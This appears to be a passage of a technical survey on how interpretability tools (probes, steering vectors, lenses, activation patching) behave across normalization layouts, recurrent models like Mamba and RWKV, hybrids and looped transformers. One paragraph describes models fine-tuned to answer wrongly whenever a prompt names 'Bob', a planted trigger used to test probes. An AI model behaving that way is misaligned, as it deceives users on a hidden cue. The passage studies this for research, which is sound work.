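Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use peri-norm. The input norm affects what the heads compute but not how their outputs combine, and its gains fold into the next matrix as in a pre-norm model. The output norm needs the same correction as in OLMo, with g computed from the block's raw output.

In MaxText, a library for training language models, the Gemma 2 block normalizes attention's output before adding it to the residual stream. It then feeds a normalized copy of the stream to the MLP and normalizes the MLP's output before adding that too. Both output norms are optional in this code, so you can't tell from the class name alone whether a model has them.

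Reblitz-Richardson's software applies the correction automatically to models with a component called post_feedforward_layernorm, and does not apply it to pre-norm models. A search for that name would miss the corresponding component in MaxText, which is called post_ffw_norm_local. A more robust method is to record the norm's input and output vectors and divide the output by the input, coordinate by coordinate. This gives g without relying on component names or on how the software stores the gains, and fails only for coordinates where the input is almost zero.

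TransformerLens lets an adapter for such models point hook_attn_out to the result of the output norm, as its *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module* documents. This corrects the block-level breakdown but not the head-level one, which still uses the raw outputs. In the earlier example, the library would report (0, 1.41) for the attention block and (0, 3) and (0, 1) for its two heads. A researcher who has verified the block-level numbers on Gemma could reasonably but wrongly assume that the head-level numbers are also correct.

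Reblitz-Richardson studied OLMo 3, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, but not Gemma, so the size of the error in Gemma is unknown. OLMo's factor of three is a poor estimate, because Gemma's input norms keep the length of the residual stream from directly affecting the size of the raw outputs.

### A null test that massive activations disabled

Two other measurements in the study differed between OLMo 3 and pre-norm models, but neither difference has been shown to be linked to normalization.

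To test whether two directions in the residual stream are more similar than chance would explain, researchers usually compare them with random directions that have the same covariance as the model's activations. If one or a few coordinates hold most of the variance, nearly all these random directions point along those coordinates and so resemble each other. The directions being tested then can't be much more similar than the random ones, even if they are related.

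The study measures this concentration with the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the activations effectively use. With λᵢ for the variance along each principal direction, it is

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2, but variances of 99 and 1 give only 1.02.

| Measurement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the largest coordinate | 59% | 32% | 1.4% |
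| Similarity that 95% of the random baseline stays below | 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Participation ratio | 1.0 | 1.5 | 43 |
| Participation ratio after standardization | 39 | 89 | 94 |

In Qwen, a similarity of 0.90 between two real directions would be unremarkable. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to a single coordinate that has essentially all the variance, but that doesn't fit the shares of 59% and 32%. More likely, several massive activations rise and fall together, forming one dominant direction.

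Standardizing each coordinate to the same variance made the test work again in most cases. Another repair removes every coordinate that holds more than 5% of the variance. The two repairs led to opposite conclusions for one direction, which scored above the controls after standardization (0.20 against 0.10) but below them after removal (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55). Reblitz-Richardson takes such a disagreement to mean that the measurement needs a different token position or prompt format.

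OLMo 3 is the only output-norm model in the table, and its layout may explain why it lacks massive activations. Kan and colleagues give this some theoretical support by showing that norms on block outputs limit how fast the stream can grow. However, the limit is loose for single coordinates. In a stream of 4,096 coordinates, a normalized write concentrated in one coordinate can reach √4,096 = 64 times that coordinate's gain, and many layers can add to it. The three models also differ in training data and other design choices, so isolating the effect of the layout would require two models that differ only in their norms.

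Such tests also failed on OLMo 3 at the last token before the model's answer, where the participation ratio was only 14.7. In a space of about 15 dimensions, a random direction has an expected projection of roughly √(3/14.7) ≈ 0.45 onto any three-dimensional subspace. Directions that should have scored high scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the random baseline's threshold of 0.557. The largest coordinate held only 0.2% of the variance at that position, so massive activations were not the cause.

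### A patching difference that came from depth

The second measurement compared patching in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. A patch between two matched prompts can go in either direction, and an asymmetry score A shows which direction has the stronger effect.

| Patched layer | Llama | OLMo 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +0.82 | −0.20 | 1.03 |
| 12 | −0.28 | −0.54 | 0.26 |

The difference between the models at layer 16 had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero (0.16 to 1.61), but most of the difference disappeared at layer 12, before either model's answer was fixed. Patches in one of the two directions had consistent effects in Llama at layers 8, 12 and 14 but almost none at layer 16, where they still worked in OLMo. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Llama's answer was already fixed by layer 16, so the comparison there measured the two models at different stages.

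The remaining 0.26 is imprecise. The study gives no confidence interval for it, and two measurements of the same patch effect in Llama at layer 12 gave −0.11 and −0.57. Both models have 32 layers, so matching them by relative depth would not have prevented the error. Normalization placement could affect how early a model's answer becomes fixed, but comparing two models from different developers can't show whether it does.

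## Probes, steering vectors and stand-in models across model families

The comparison of Llama and OLMo showed that it is hard to attribute a difference between two models to their normalization layouts. It gets harder when researchers apply a method to a dozen model families, as they often do with probes and steering vectors, or use an open model to explain a closed one.

### What a fresh probe can absorb

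Unlike a lens, which applies the model's final norm and unembedding at every layer, a probe learns its weights from the layer it reads, so it can fit whatever directions, offsets and gains the model uses there. If a second model stores the same content in rotated coordinates, a new probe trained on that model learns rotated weights.

A linear probe's fixed weights can't reproduce a norm's division, because the divisor differs from token to token. A probe on raw states can also use their vector length, which normalization removes. The choice between probing the residual stream and probing a block's normalized input therefore matters.

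Information that a model stores as a length becomes harder to read after normalization. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) analyzes a state A + nC, where n is a count and A and C are fixed vectors at right angles. Before normalization, a linear readout recovers n exactly. Afterwards, the part along C is proportional to

ωn / √(1 + (ωn)²), with ω = ‖C‖/‖A‖

With ω = 1, this gives 0.71 for a count of 1, 0.89 for 2 and 0.995 for 10, so large counts are almost indistinguishable. A small ω keeps the curve nearly straight, but then the readout needs large weights. The error can be made arbitrarily small, but never zero.

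The concepts that researchers usually probe for don't seem to depend on the length of the state vector. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2 models. Probes trained on states rescaled to length 1 did about as well as probes trained on raw states, and probes given only the length performed near chance.

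### Syntactic probes on pre-norm and post-norm models

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs*, applied the same probing method to both layouts. Their structural probe tries to recover a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. It learns a matrix B that maps each state to 64 dimensions, such that for words i and j

‖B(x_i − x_j)‖² ≈ number of links between i and j in the tree

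An algorithm then joins the mapped words into the tree with the shortest total length. The score is the share of correct links, ignoring their direction and type.

This probe can absorb every part of a LayerNorm except the division by σ(x_i). The bias β cancels in the difference x_i − x_j, and B can apply the gains and subtract the mean. To measure the division's effect, Vigneaux and colleagues trained probes on GPT-2's raw states and on layer-normalized copies. The best scores were 0.7755 for raw states and 0.7741 for normalized ones. Averaged over all the points they probed, normalized states scored 0.005 lower, and the gap exceeded 0.015 only at the deepest points, where the states grow sharply in length.

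Growth in state length alone wouldn't cause a gap, because B could absorb a divisor that was the same for every token. There would also have to be differences in length between tokens, or a training problem. Vigneaux and colleagues used the same learning rate at every depth, which may work less well for very long states.

The table lists all the models in the study. Encoders read text in both directions, and decoders see only earlier tokens.

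| Model | Layout | Type | Best score | Location of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | post-norm | encoder | 0.815 | block 8 of 12 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | post-norm | encoder | 0.788 | block 9 of 12 |
| ModernBERT-base | pre-norm | encoder | 0.762 | block 15 of 22 |
| GPT-2-base | pre-norm | decoder | 0.776 | block 8 of 12 |
| GPT-J-6B | pre-norm | decoder | 0.783 | block 8 of 28 |
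| RoBERTa-Shuffle-n1 | post-norm | encoder | 0.093 | block 9 of 12 |

BERT and DeBERTa score higher than all the pre-norm models, but this is weak evidence for an advantage of post-norm. DeBERTa leads GPT-J by only 0.005, and each point comes from a single trained probe, so there is no estimate of random variation. ModernBERT, which is pre-norm, also differs from BERT in its training data and how it encodes word positions.

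The last row shows a much larger effect of training. RoBERTa-Shuffle has a post-norm design close to BERT's, but its developers trained it on sentences with scrambled word order, and the probe recovered almost no syntax from it. In the other five models, the probe had trouble with the same kinds of links, mainly those between distant words and those whose head can be many different words. Distance, the spread of distances and the variety of heads together explained 61% to 75% of the variation between link types in each model.

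### Scale and outlier coordinates

Many probing studies first standardize the states by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) points out that this can't change whether a linear probe with an offset can separate two classes. It can still change which probe training produces.

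Ridge regression, for example, adds a penalty on large weights:

loss = prediction error + λ‖W‖²

Suppose two coordinates carry the same information, one with a standard deviation of 100 and the other with 0.1. A probe needs a weight of 0.01 on the first or 10 on the second to produce the same output. An L2 penalty is a million times larger for the second weight, so a penalized probe will rely on the first coordinate. Dropping the penalty has its own risk, since *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that unpenalized probes favor features that don't hold up when researchers intervene on them.

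Readouts based on a difference of averages are even more vulnerable to noisy coordinates, because they never learn to ignore them. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) subtracts the average state at wrong answer options from the average state at correct ones. The resulting direction should reveal which answer the model represents as correct, even when it gives another. On Gemma 3, accuracy was 0.389 with raw states and 0.735 with standardized ones, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Gemma 3 normalizes every block's output, so output norms don't remove the need to standardize.

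Pre-norm models also differ greatly from one another. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but no more than 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B, which is also pre-norm. OLMo 2 7B, which uses output norms, had values similar to Llama's. The effect also depends on the token. Reblitz-Richardson found that the coordinate that dominates Llama 3.1's states at ordinary text tokens causes no problems at the token where the model's answer is determined.

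If a probe was trained on standardized activations, its weights must be converted before a researcher can use them as a direction for an intervention. Let s be the vector of standard deviations and w the probe's weights. In the model's coordinates, the probe measures the state along w/s, but moving the standardized state along w means adding s ⊙ w to the residual stream. With s = (100, 1) and w = (1, 1), these directions are (0.01, 1) and (100, 1), which are almost at right angles to each other, and neither is parallel to w.

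### Steering vectors and the length of the state

Steering usually adds a unit vector s, scaled by a fixed coefficient α, to the residual stream. The effect depends on the state's length. If α is 10 and the state is at right angles to s, a state of length 10 turns by 45 degrees, while a state of length 40 turns by only about 14. A coefficient tuned on one model, layer or even token may therefore be far too weak or too strong on another.

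Aparin and Gaintseva set the angle directly. If a state has length r and its cosine with s is c, the coefficient that brings the cosine to a target γ is

α = r · ( γ · √(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c )

They found that the length of the state varied much more between prompts in Gemma 2 than in Llama or Qwen, and they attribute this to Gemma's "post-norm architecture". But Gemma 2 uses peri-norm, and was the only model in the comparison that did. Measuring OLMo 2 would show whether output norms have this effect in another model.

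The length of the state also affected how well the steered models wrote. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned each state to a cosine of 0.7 without changing its length, perplexity rose sharply. Making the turned state 20% longer lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the scores for the intended behavior by at most 2.5 percentage points.

They suggest that a state of fixed length has too little room for both the added concept and the original content. The arithmetic supports this, since a state that starts at right angles to s keeps only √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 71% of its original content after the turn, or 86% with the extra length. In a pre-norm model, later blocks don't shrink their writes to match, so those writes overwhelm the weakened content more easily.

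### Three steering methods on up to 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods whose original papers had covered only a few models. It tested DoLa on 10 models from 7 families, and the other two methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

DoLa tries to make answers more factual by using the logit lens. It finds the earlier layer whose prediction q_P differs most from the final prediction q_L, then scores each reasonably likely token by

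log( q_L(token) / q_P(token) )

This method favors tokens that gained probability late in the network. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it raised Llama 1 7B's accuracy from 0.26 to 0.32 and Pythia 6.9B's from 0.23 to 0.26. The other eight models gained little or nothing, and some got worse. Pythia got worse on a second test of factual accuracy.

Part of DoLa's original success came from a scoring error. The evaluation added up unnormalized scores over all the tokens of an answer, which favored long answers. Da Silva and colleagues reproduced the effect without DoLa by shifting Llama's logits to be positive, adding 20 to all of them, and scoring answers the same way. Accuracy again rose to 0.32.

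Function vectors and task vectors are both meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt for a task such as naming a country's capital. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the attention heads most important for the task. The researcher adds it to the residual stream on a prompt without examples. A task vector is a whole residual stream state from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the state in a prompt without them. The table gives the share of model and task combinations that reached a given fraction of the accuracy obtained with five examples.

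| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Da Silva and colleagues blame the assumptions behind the methods. DoLa relies on the assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually over the layers, but in most models the right and wrong answers both stayed improbable until the same late layer, where both became more probable. Function vectors rely on the assumption that a few heads carry the information about a task. For country capitals, two of GPT-J's 448 heads were nearly enough, while Mistral 7B, which is also pre-norm, needed at least 128 of its 1,024.

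Another possible reason is that some behaviors have no single direction to steer along. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering worked better when the activation differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions. Researchers can measure this similarity on any architecture before steering.

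### Architecture, training and scale

Da Silva and colleagues found no clear link between these failures and the models' architectures. Their list of architectural features includes the type of norm but not its placement, so they couldn't have detected an effect of placement.

Their data contain better evidence about training. Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 7B have the same number of layers and heads, widths and vocabulary size, but Llama 2 had twice as much training text and a longer context window. DoLa helped Llama 1 by 6 percentage points and Llama 2 by less than half a point, so training is the most likely cause. Chat models also share an architecture with their base models, yet further training improved the average result for function vectors and worsened it for task vectors.

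In checkpoints of the first OLMo, the late rise in answer probabilities was already present after 100 billion tokens, long before the second stage of pretraining on better text. This doesn't support the idea that the second stage causes the rise. Scale had a less consistent effect. Task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, but function vectors did especially badly on the largest Gemma 2.

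Da Silva and colleagues noted one architectural exception, Gemma 2 9B. In its early layers, the logit lens gave the top token a probability of almost 1. They connect this to the model's training on another model's predictions. But their formula for the lens leaves out the final normalization. If their code does too, hidden states with large magnitudes would produce extreme logits regardless of how the model was trained.

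Function vectors may have a similar problem on OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, because summing raw head outputs would leave out these models' output norms. Function vectors worked about as well on OLMo 2 as on the first OLMo, so this error, if the code made it, had little effect there.

### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Companies that keep their models closed may still report the probabilities of a few likely next tokens. *Surrogate Fidelity* uses these to test when an open model can stand in for a closed one. It compares eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The basic quantity is the log-odds of "true" over "false":

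ℓ = log p(true) − log p(false)

Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation r² between two models' log-odds across all the questions. For attribution fidelity, the researchers delete one sentence at a time from the prompt, record how much ℓ changes, and correlate the changes between the two models. High attribution fidelity means the same sentences influence both models.

Median fidelity was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered attribution fidelity to 0.168. Models that agree on an answer can therefore rely on different parts of the text.

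Much of the agreement on predictions comes from both models separating true statements from false ones. Suppose two models give log-odds that average 3 for true statements and −3 for false ones, with independent random variation of standard deviation 2. The r² between their log-odds is 0.48 over all statements, even though the log-odds are uncorrelated within each group.

| BoolQ questions included | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
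|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

When both models answer correctly, their attributions agree more than their predictions do. This reversal is partly a selection effect, because keeping only correct answers narrows the range of log-odds, which lowers their correlation.

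For the open models, the researchers could also examine the final states. Deleting a sentence changed the states of two models by similar amounts (r² = 0.843), but how far the change pointed towards "true" or "false" was only weakly correlated between them (0.201). Attention patterns were very similar across models (0.904) but almost useless for predicting which sentences mattered (0.002). The final norm's divisor explains little of the disagreement. Its contribution to each attribution was 6% to 16% as large as the direct effect, and it opposed the direct effect about half the time.

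The researchers also used the logit lens to track both measures through the layers of five open models. Both started low and rose about halfway through. The logit lens is often inaccurate at early layers, so to test whether this pattern was an artifact, they trained tuned lenses on separate BoolQ questions. The curves changed little. This is reassuring because a tuned lens is trained to predict the final answer, which could easily have made early layers look more alike. The researchers call this check exploratory, and it used one training run and a small number of layers.

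A stand-in can still be useful for some prompts. When a single passage sentence strongly supported Qwen2.5-14B's own answer, Qwen identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing by word overlap. On the remaining prompts, Qwen succeeded 47% of the time.

### What comparisons between families can show

*Surrogate Fidelity* examined the internals of only pre-norm Qwen and Llama models. Their disagreements show that two models with the same layout can rely on different evidence, but they don't show whether a difference in layout would increase the disagreement. The closest pair was Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, with an attribution fidelity of 0.826. These two models share an architecture and much of their training, so the result can't show how much each factor contributes to their agreement.

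Comparing OLMo with OLMo 2 comes closer to a test of layout, because both have the same developer. But OLMo 2 also added QK-norm and trained on almost twice as many tokens. Similar steering results in the two generations make a large effect of output norms less likely, though the effects of two changes could have cancelled out.

Kim and colleagues trained models to compare post-norm, pre-norm and peri-norm. Training the same probes and steering vectors on each of these models would show whether results vary more between layouts than between random seeds. Until someone runs this test, when a probe or steering vector fails on a new model family, the cause could be the family's layout, its training or the method itself.

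## Mamba and RWKV: recurrent models that keep the residual stream

Mamba and RWKV have no attention, but they share GPT-2's pre-norm layout, so the residual stream is still a plain sum of writes. Testing the standard tools on these models helps show whether the tools depend on attention or only on the pre-norm residual stream.

### How a recurrent state replaces attention

Attention stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. A Mamba block instead keeps a state s of fixed size and updates it at each token t:

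s_t = A_t · s_{t−1} + B_t · u_t

y_t = C_t · s_t + D · u_t

Here u_t is the block's input after a projection and a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. A_t determines how much of the old state is kept, B_t determines what the current token adds to it, and C_t determines what the block reads from it. All three depend on the current token. A gate then multiplies y_t coordinate by coordinate, and an output matrix maps the result to the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. Mamba stacks only these blocks, with no MLPs, while RWKV alternates recurrent blocks with blocks that resemble MLPs.

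If the state is a single number, with A = 0.5, B = C = 1 and D = 0, then inputs of 4, 0 and 2 give states of 4, 2 and 3. The last state contains 1 from the first token and 2 from the third, but an analyst can't recover that split from the 3 alone. Attention would keep a separate entry for each token, and the analyst could block any one of them.

Each layer's recurrent state passes from token to token within that layer and affects other layers only through what the block writes to the residual stream. The state can therefore hold information that is missing from the residual stream at the same position. A transformer's stored keys and values can also hold such information, but each one belongs to a known token.

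### Lenses, steering and probes in 2024

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) expected the logit lens and tuned lens to work on recurrent models because both lenses rely on pre-norm residual blocks, which Mamba and RWKV also have. They compared three sizes of Mamba and a 3-billion-parameter RWKV with Pythia, all trained on the same data.

As in transformers, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth. The logit lens did about equally well on Mamba and RWKV in later layers but much worse on Mamba in early ones, where it returned the input token. Paulo and colleagues attribute this early-layer gap to Mamba's tied embeddings, since the other models have untied ones. The tuned lens was also worse on Mamba at the same relative depth. They suspect the same cause, so recurrence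 isn't needed to explain either difference.

The steering experiments compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer with the same pretraining data. Both models were first fine-tuned for chat, then steered with vectors for seven behaviors, such as hallucination and sycophancy. The largest change in the probability of a behavior was 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and some behaviors barely changed in either model. RWKV 7B responded less strongly than Llama 2 7B on some behaviors but more consistently. These two models had different chat training, so that comparison is weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

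Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent state directly. They took the difference between RWKV's states after "Use French" and "Write in English" and added half of it to the state once, just before the response. The model then told its whole story in French. Ordinary steering instead adds a vector to the residual stream at every generated token. Steering both the state and the stream had less effect than the two separate effects added together, possibly because changing the stream already changes the state.

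The probing experiment used eleven versions of each model, one per task, fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". The probes were trained on easy questions that mentioned "Alice" instead, then tested on identifying the correct answers to hard "Bob" questions. The table gives the average AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| Probe | Mamba 2.8B | BTLM-3B |
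|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference of means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The paper's summary gives 0.52 for the last BTLM figure, but its scores for the eleven tasks average 0.71, so the 0.52 is probably a copying error. Mamba's small lead does not hold in a related test, where a detector used the probes' outputs to tell "Bob" prompts from "Alice" prompts and scored 0.76 to 0.82 on Mamba and 0.81 to 0.85 on BTLM. All the probes read the residual stream, so they provide no evidence about the recurrent state.

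### What to patch instead of an attention head

Activation patching works on models without attention layers because it only requires an activation to replace. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) applied it to Mamba-2.8b on 400 facts. For example, they changed "Michael Jordan professionally played" to "Pelé professionally played", then restored activations from the original run.

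Restoring the residual stream recovered the right answer at the last token of the subject, in early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt, after about layer 46 of 64. Earlier work had found the same two places in GPT models, where MLP outputs matter mainly at the subject and attention outputs mainly at the end of the prompt. In Mamba, the recurrence's output mattered only at the end of the prompt, like attention, but no component had a strong effect only at the subject.

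Other methods carried over well. Sharma and colleagues inserted new facts with small edits to the weights, most reliably in a block's output matrix. A linear approximation of the model also recovered more than half of the facts for 10 of 26 relations, compared with 11 for Pythia-2.8b.

Attention knock-out, which cuts the connection between two chosen tokens, did not carry over to Mamba. Mamba's nonlinear convolution mixes neighboring tokens before the state combines them with everything earlier, which makes one token's contribution to another hard to remove. Sharma and colleagues instead replaced a token's input to the convolution and recurrence with an average, which cuts it off from all later tokens. Doing this to the subject at layers 43 to 48 made the right answer much less likely. The result suggests where the information moves, but not whether the last token gets it directly or through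 a token in between.

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) stud ​ies a three-name version of the IOI task on a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used path patching between layers, which works in Mamba because its residual stream is a sum. Within a layer, they patched the convolution, the input to the recurrence and the state.

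Most of the evidence pointed to layer 39. Its convolution shifts each name one position forward, and its recurrence then carries the names to the last token. When the researchers subtracted one name's average vector from the input to the recurrence and added another's, the model's answer changed as intended more than 95% of the time. The vectors were interchangeable among the first three name positions but much less so with the repeated names in the second sentence, so some earlier layer must already have moved information between tokens.

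| Unit in a transformer | Closest unit in Mamba |
|---|---|
| attention block's output | recurrence's output |
| head that attends to the previous token | one position of the convolution |
| stored keys and values | recurrent state |
| attention weight between two tokens | none that is easy to isolate |

Mamba-3, a later version, divides its recurrence into heads, which can be patched individually. Chang, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Mamba-3 Integration Rules*, studied a parameter that divides each head's weight between the current token and the previous one. Setting it to one half throughout layer 3 of a 443-million-parameter model raised the loss by 0.52 nats per token. Restoring the current token's learned contribution in 9 of the layer's 32 heads reduced the increase to 0.007. Most such heads have memories shorter than two tokens, so a recurrent state isn't always a long-term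 memory.

### What the state holds

In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) built a Jacobian lens for the recurrent state. It averages derivatives with respect to the state instead of the residual stream and includes effects that pass through later states. They tested it on the six sets of hidden-concept prompts from Anthropic's original work. The table shows how well each readout of Mamba-2 ranked the hidden concept, on a scale from 0 to 1.

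| Prompts | Stream | Stream and scrambled state | State | Stream and state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.475 | 0.431 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Other languages | 0.362 | 0.312 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Arithmetic | 0.460 | 0.515 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Rhyme | 0.029 | 0.092 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.117 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Misspelled words | 0.303 | 0.350 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

The state lens also beat the logit lens and tuned lens on all six sets. The scrambled-state column is a control in which the state's coordinates are shuffled. Even the shuffled state improved on the stream alone in four sets, so a small gain over the stream doesn't prove that the state contains the concept. The real state did better than the shuffled one on all six, though only slightly on rhyme.

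One prompt asks what lies across the northern border of the U.S. state that contains the Space Needle. At block 28, the state lens ranks "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" drops out of the top 100 at every block over the tokens "its northern border" and returns only at the last token. The reverse happens for a question about the emerald birthstone, where "May" appears in the stream but never in the state lens's top 100.

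Word lists provide a broader test. Near the end of an 80-word list, an average of 6.7 earlier words appeared among the top five predictions of Mamba-2's state lens in at least one block. Wang and Reid's figures imply an average of about 0.5 for Mamba-2's residual stream. The average for Pythia's residual stream was 2.1, but Pythia can attend back to the list, so it depends less on carrying the words forward.

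A concept that a lens can read from the state may still be hard to use in an intervention. When Wang and Reid inserted a concept into Mamba-3's state and asked the model to name it, the model did so in 49 of 101 trials, compared with 6 of 101 when they inserted it into the residual stream. Inserting a concept into Mamba-2's state worked in only 4 of 99 trials, despite that model's good readouts. On two-step questions, one way of swapping the hidden concept in Mamba-3's state produced the correct new answer in 16 of 90 trials, but applying the same edit to the state and stream together never produced it.

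### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

Pure recurrent models remain rare among large language models, but hybrids are now common. According to *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026), hybrids have begun to challenge the attention-only transformer as the default design. Most alternate recurrent and attention layers. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) explains that recurrent layers track long texts efficiently, while attention retrieves exact details that are hard to compress into a fixed-size state. Qwen3.5 has three recurrent layers for each attention layer, so the joint-patching results on Qwen3.5-9B already came from a hybrid.

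The first studies attributed retrieval entirely to attention. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off attention in two RecurrentGemma models and in Jamba, and accuracy at finding a fact in a long text fell to zero. In Jamba, about 15% of the attention heads were enough for nearly perfect retrieval. The drop to zero shows that these models need attention for retrieval, but the experiment never removed the recurrent layers, so it can't show that they contribute nothing.

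Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) did remove them in *Who Asks, Who Answers*. Their prompts contain a small dictionary and a question about the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, attention layer 19 looks up the value, but the three recurrent layers before it build the query that determines which entry it finds. The researchers copied those three layers' outputs at the last token from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another. The model then answered the first prompt's question 99% of the time. Copying the layers' recurrent states worked equally well, while copying their input at the last token had no effect. The information about which key was requested was evidently in the recurrent states, not in the residual stream at that position.

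Three standard procedures would have missed this:

- Patching one layer at a time had almost no effect, because the query depends on all three layers.
- Removing the three layers left accuracy at 100%. Layer 19's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but later attention layers recovered the answer.
- A readout equivalent to the logit lens gave chance performance until layer 19. A query for a later layer is not a prediction of the next token, so this readout has no way to show it.

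In the 27-billion-parameter version, patching any single group of recurrent layers didn't redirect the answer, so Zeng and colleagues had to patch several together. The Jacobian lens may also be less useful on hybrids. In Nemotron 3.5, Wang and Reid's lens for the residual stream beat the logit lens on only one of the six prompt sets, and their state lens doesn't cover attention's keys and values.

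Probe results need similar care, because a probe can read information that the model no longer uses. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) studied two-step questions. For example, a model is told that a ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, then asked where the ball is. In all twelve models, including dense transformers, an attention layer converts "Alice" into "garden". In three hybrids where this is the last attention layer, "Alice" had no usable effect after that layer, but a probe could still read it from the residual stream.

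Researchers disagree about whether a hybrid can also look things up in its recurrent state. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) processed a context with Qwen3.5-4B or Falcon-H1-3B, then kept either the stored keys and values or the recurrent state. The models retained 64% to 98% of their accuracy on lookup tasks with only the keys and values, and none of it with only the state.

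The state did control the language of the answer. After the instruction to answer only in French, a model with just the keys and values could name the requested language but replied in English, while a model with just the state replied in French. This fits the earlier finding by Paulo and colleagues, who steered RWKV into French through its state.

Kale and colleagues found a limited form of lookup in the recurrent layers after the last attention layer. They replaced those layers' states with states from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped locations. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of Alice's new location by 1.3 to 2.7.

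The two results are compatible. Afendulev and colleagues counted only exact answers, and the shift that Kale and colleagues measured was usually too small to change the model's first choice. The studies also tested different models, and lookup from the state can vary even between closely related models. Nemotron Nano 9B v2 shows the effect, but the 12-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA pruned and distilled to make it does not.

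## Looped transformers: Ouro and Huginn

Looped transformers run the same layers several times before predicting a token, repeating computation along the network's depth rather than along the text as Mamba and RWKV do. This adds computation but no parameters, and it changes what counts as a layer and which states the output step can read.

### Two ways to loop

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, introduced Ouro. Its larger version has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times. The unembedding makes a prediction at the end of every loop, and training penalizes errors in all four. A small exit gate gives each loop t a probability p(t) of being the right place to stop, and the loss for one token is

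loss = Σ_t p(t) · ℓ_t − β · H(p)

where ℓ_t is the prediction error after loop t and H(p) is the entropy of the gate's probabilities. The entropy term keeps the gate from always choosing the last loop.

Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model by Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, repeats only part of the network. An opening block of two layers turns the text into vectors e. A core of four layers then starts from random noise s₀ and repeatedly computes

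s_i = Core(e, s_{i−1})

A final two-layer block, the coda, turns the last state into a prediction. The core receives e at every recurrence, whereas Ouro receives the text only once, at the start. Huginn's developers randomly varied the number of recurrences during training, with a mean of 32, and computed the loss only after the coda.

The Ouro and Huginn papers both call their norm placement "sandwich", but the layouts differ. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) reports that Ouro uses peri-norm and also normalizes the stream after each loop. Huginn's update is x ← Norm(x + F(Norm(x))), which rescales the stream after every block, as post-norm does. Ouro's stream is therefore a plain sum of writes within one loop but not across loops, and Huginn's is never a plain sum. Direct logit attribution can still divide up Ouro's last loop if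 the analyst uses the normalized block outputs and treats the state entering the loop as a single term.

### What "layer 30" means in a looped model

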